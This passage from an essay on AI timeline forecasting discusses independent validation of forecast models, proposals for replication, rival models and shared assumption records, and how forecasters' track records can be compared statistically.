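A better test would have three people each set the inputs for a different anchor, without knowing the others' answers or Kokotajlo's. If their dates still agreed, that would be good evidence. The current agreement mostly shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about uplift, revenue and time horizon are consistent with one another. This is still somewhat useful, because comparing the dates could have revealed an inconsistency.

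### Independent validation

titotal did the audit in spare time, and the $500 came afterwards. Sarma and colleagues want this sort of work to become a permanent institution. They argue that models which influence expectations and investment deserve as much adversarial scrutiny as climate or economic models, and that small teams have built most of them with little systematic outside review. They propose:

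- independent replication of Cotra's model and others like it, with tests of which inputs matter most;
- rival models with different structures, to find out whether existing models agree because they are right or because they share a blind spot;
- "red teams" that look for the conditions under which a forecast would fail;
- a shared record of the assumptions in each leading model.

They also want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and the work to be spread across universities, governments and civil society so that it doesn't depend on one funder.

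The case for replication is strong, since a single coding mistake shifted a famous forecast by nine months. A shared record of assumptions would take little work and would have helped with Kokotajlo's anchors by showing where seemingly separate estimates rely on the same input. Rival models may be the most valuable, however. Replication can confirm that a program works as intended, but titotal's two curves show that a model with a different structure can fit the same data and give a completely different date.

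Validation also requires information that companies hold. Anyone can rerun the uplift calculation, but the result depends on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI companies start measuring how much of their research is done by AI, in a format they could later share. They admit that companies may be reluctant to do this alone, for competitive reasons and because the figures might attract regulators.

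### Track records

Some forecasters can't or won't explain how they reach their numbers. Critics who tried to reconstruct Karnofsky's forecast couldn't work out how much weight he had given each source, and the typical survey respondent explains even less. Readers can still judge forecasters who have a track record, much as people can trust a weather forecast without understanding the physics.

Comparing forecasters' track records takes a fair number of forecasts. Suppose one person's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time and another's only 50% of the time. After 25 predictions each, this 20-point gap could easily be luck, because chance alone would typically shift it by about 14 points. The gap would be reasonably clear after around 50 predictions each. Questions about AI benchmarks would require more predictions, because one strong new model can settle many of them at once.

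Sarma and colleagues propose holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to forecasters who do well. They cite an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters were furthest off. In the second year the machine learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low, so their good general record didn't carry over to AI.

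There is no established way to turn a short-term record into a weight on a forecast for 2040, and the results in the previous section suggest the connection is weak. Writers who state their forecasts in words can't build up a record until they attach numbers.

A track record also doesn't show when a forecaster's method is about to stop working. Someone may have predicted benchmark scores very well by extending recent trends, but would do badly if progress suddenly slowed. If the forecaster had published a model, readers could see that it relied on the trend, whereas with only the track record they would find out after the forecasts had failed.
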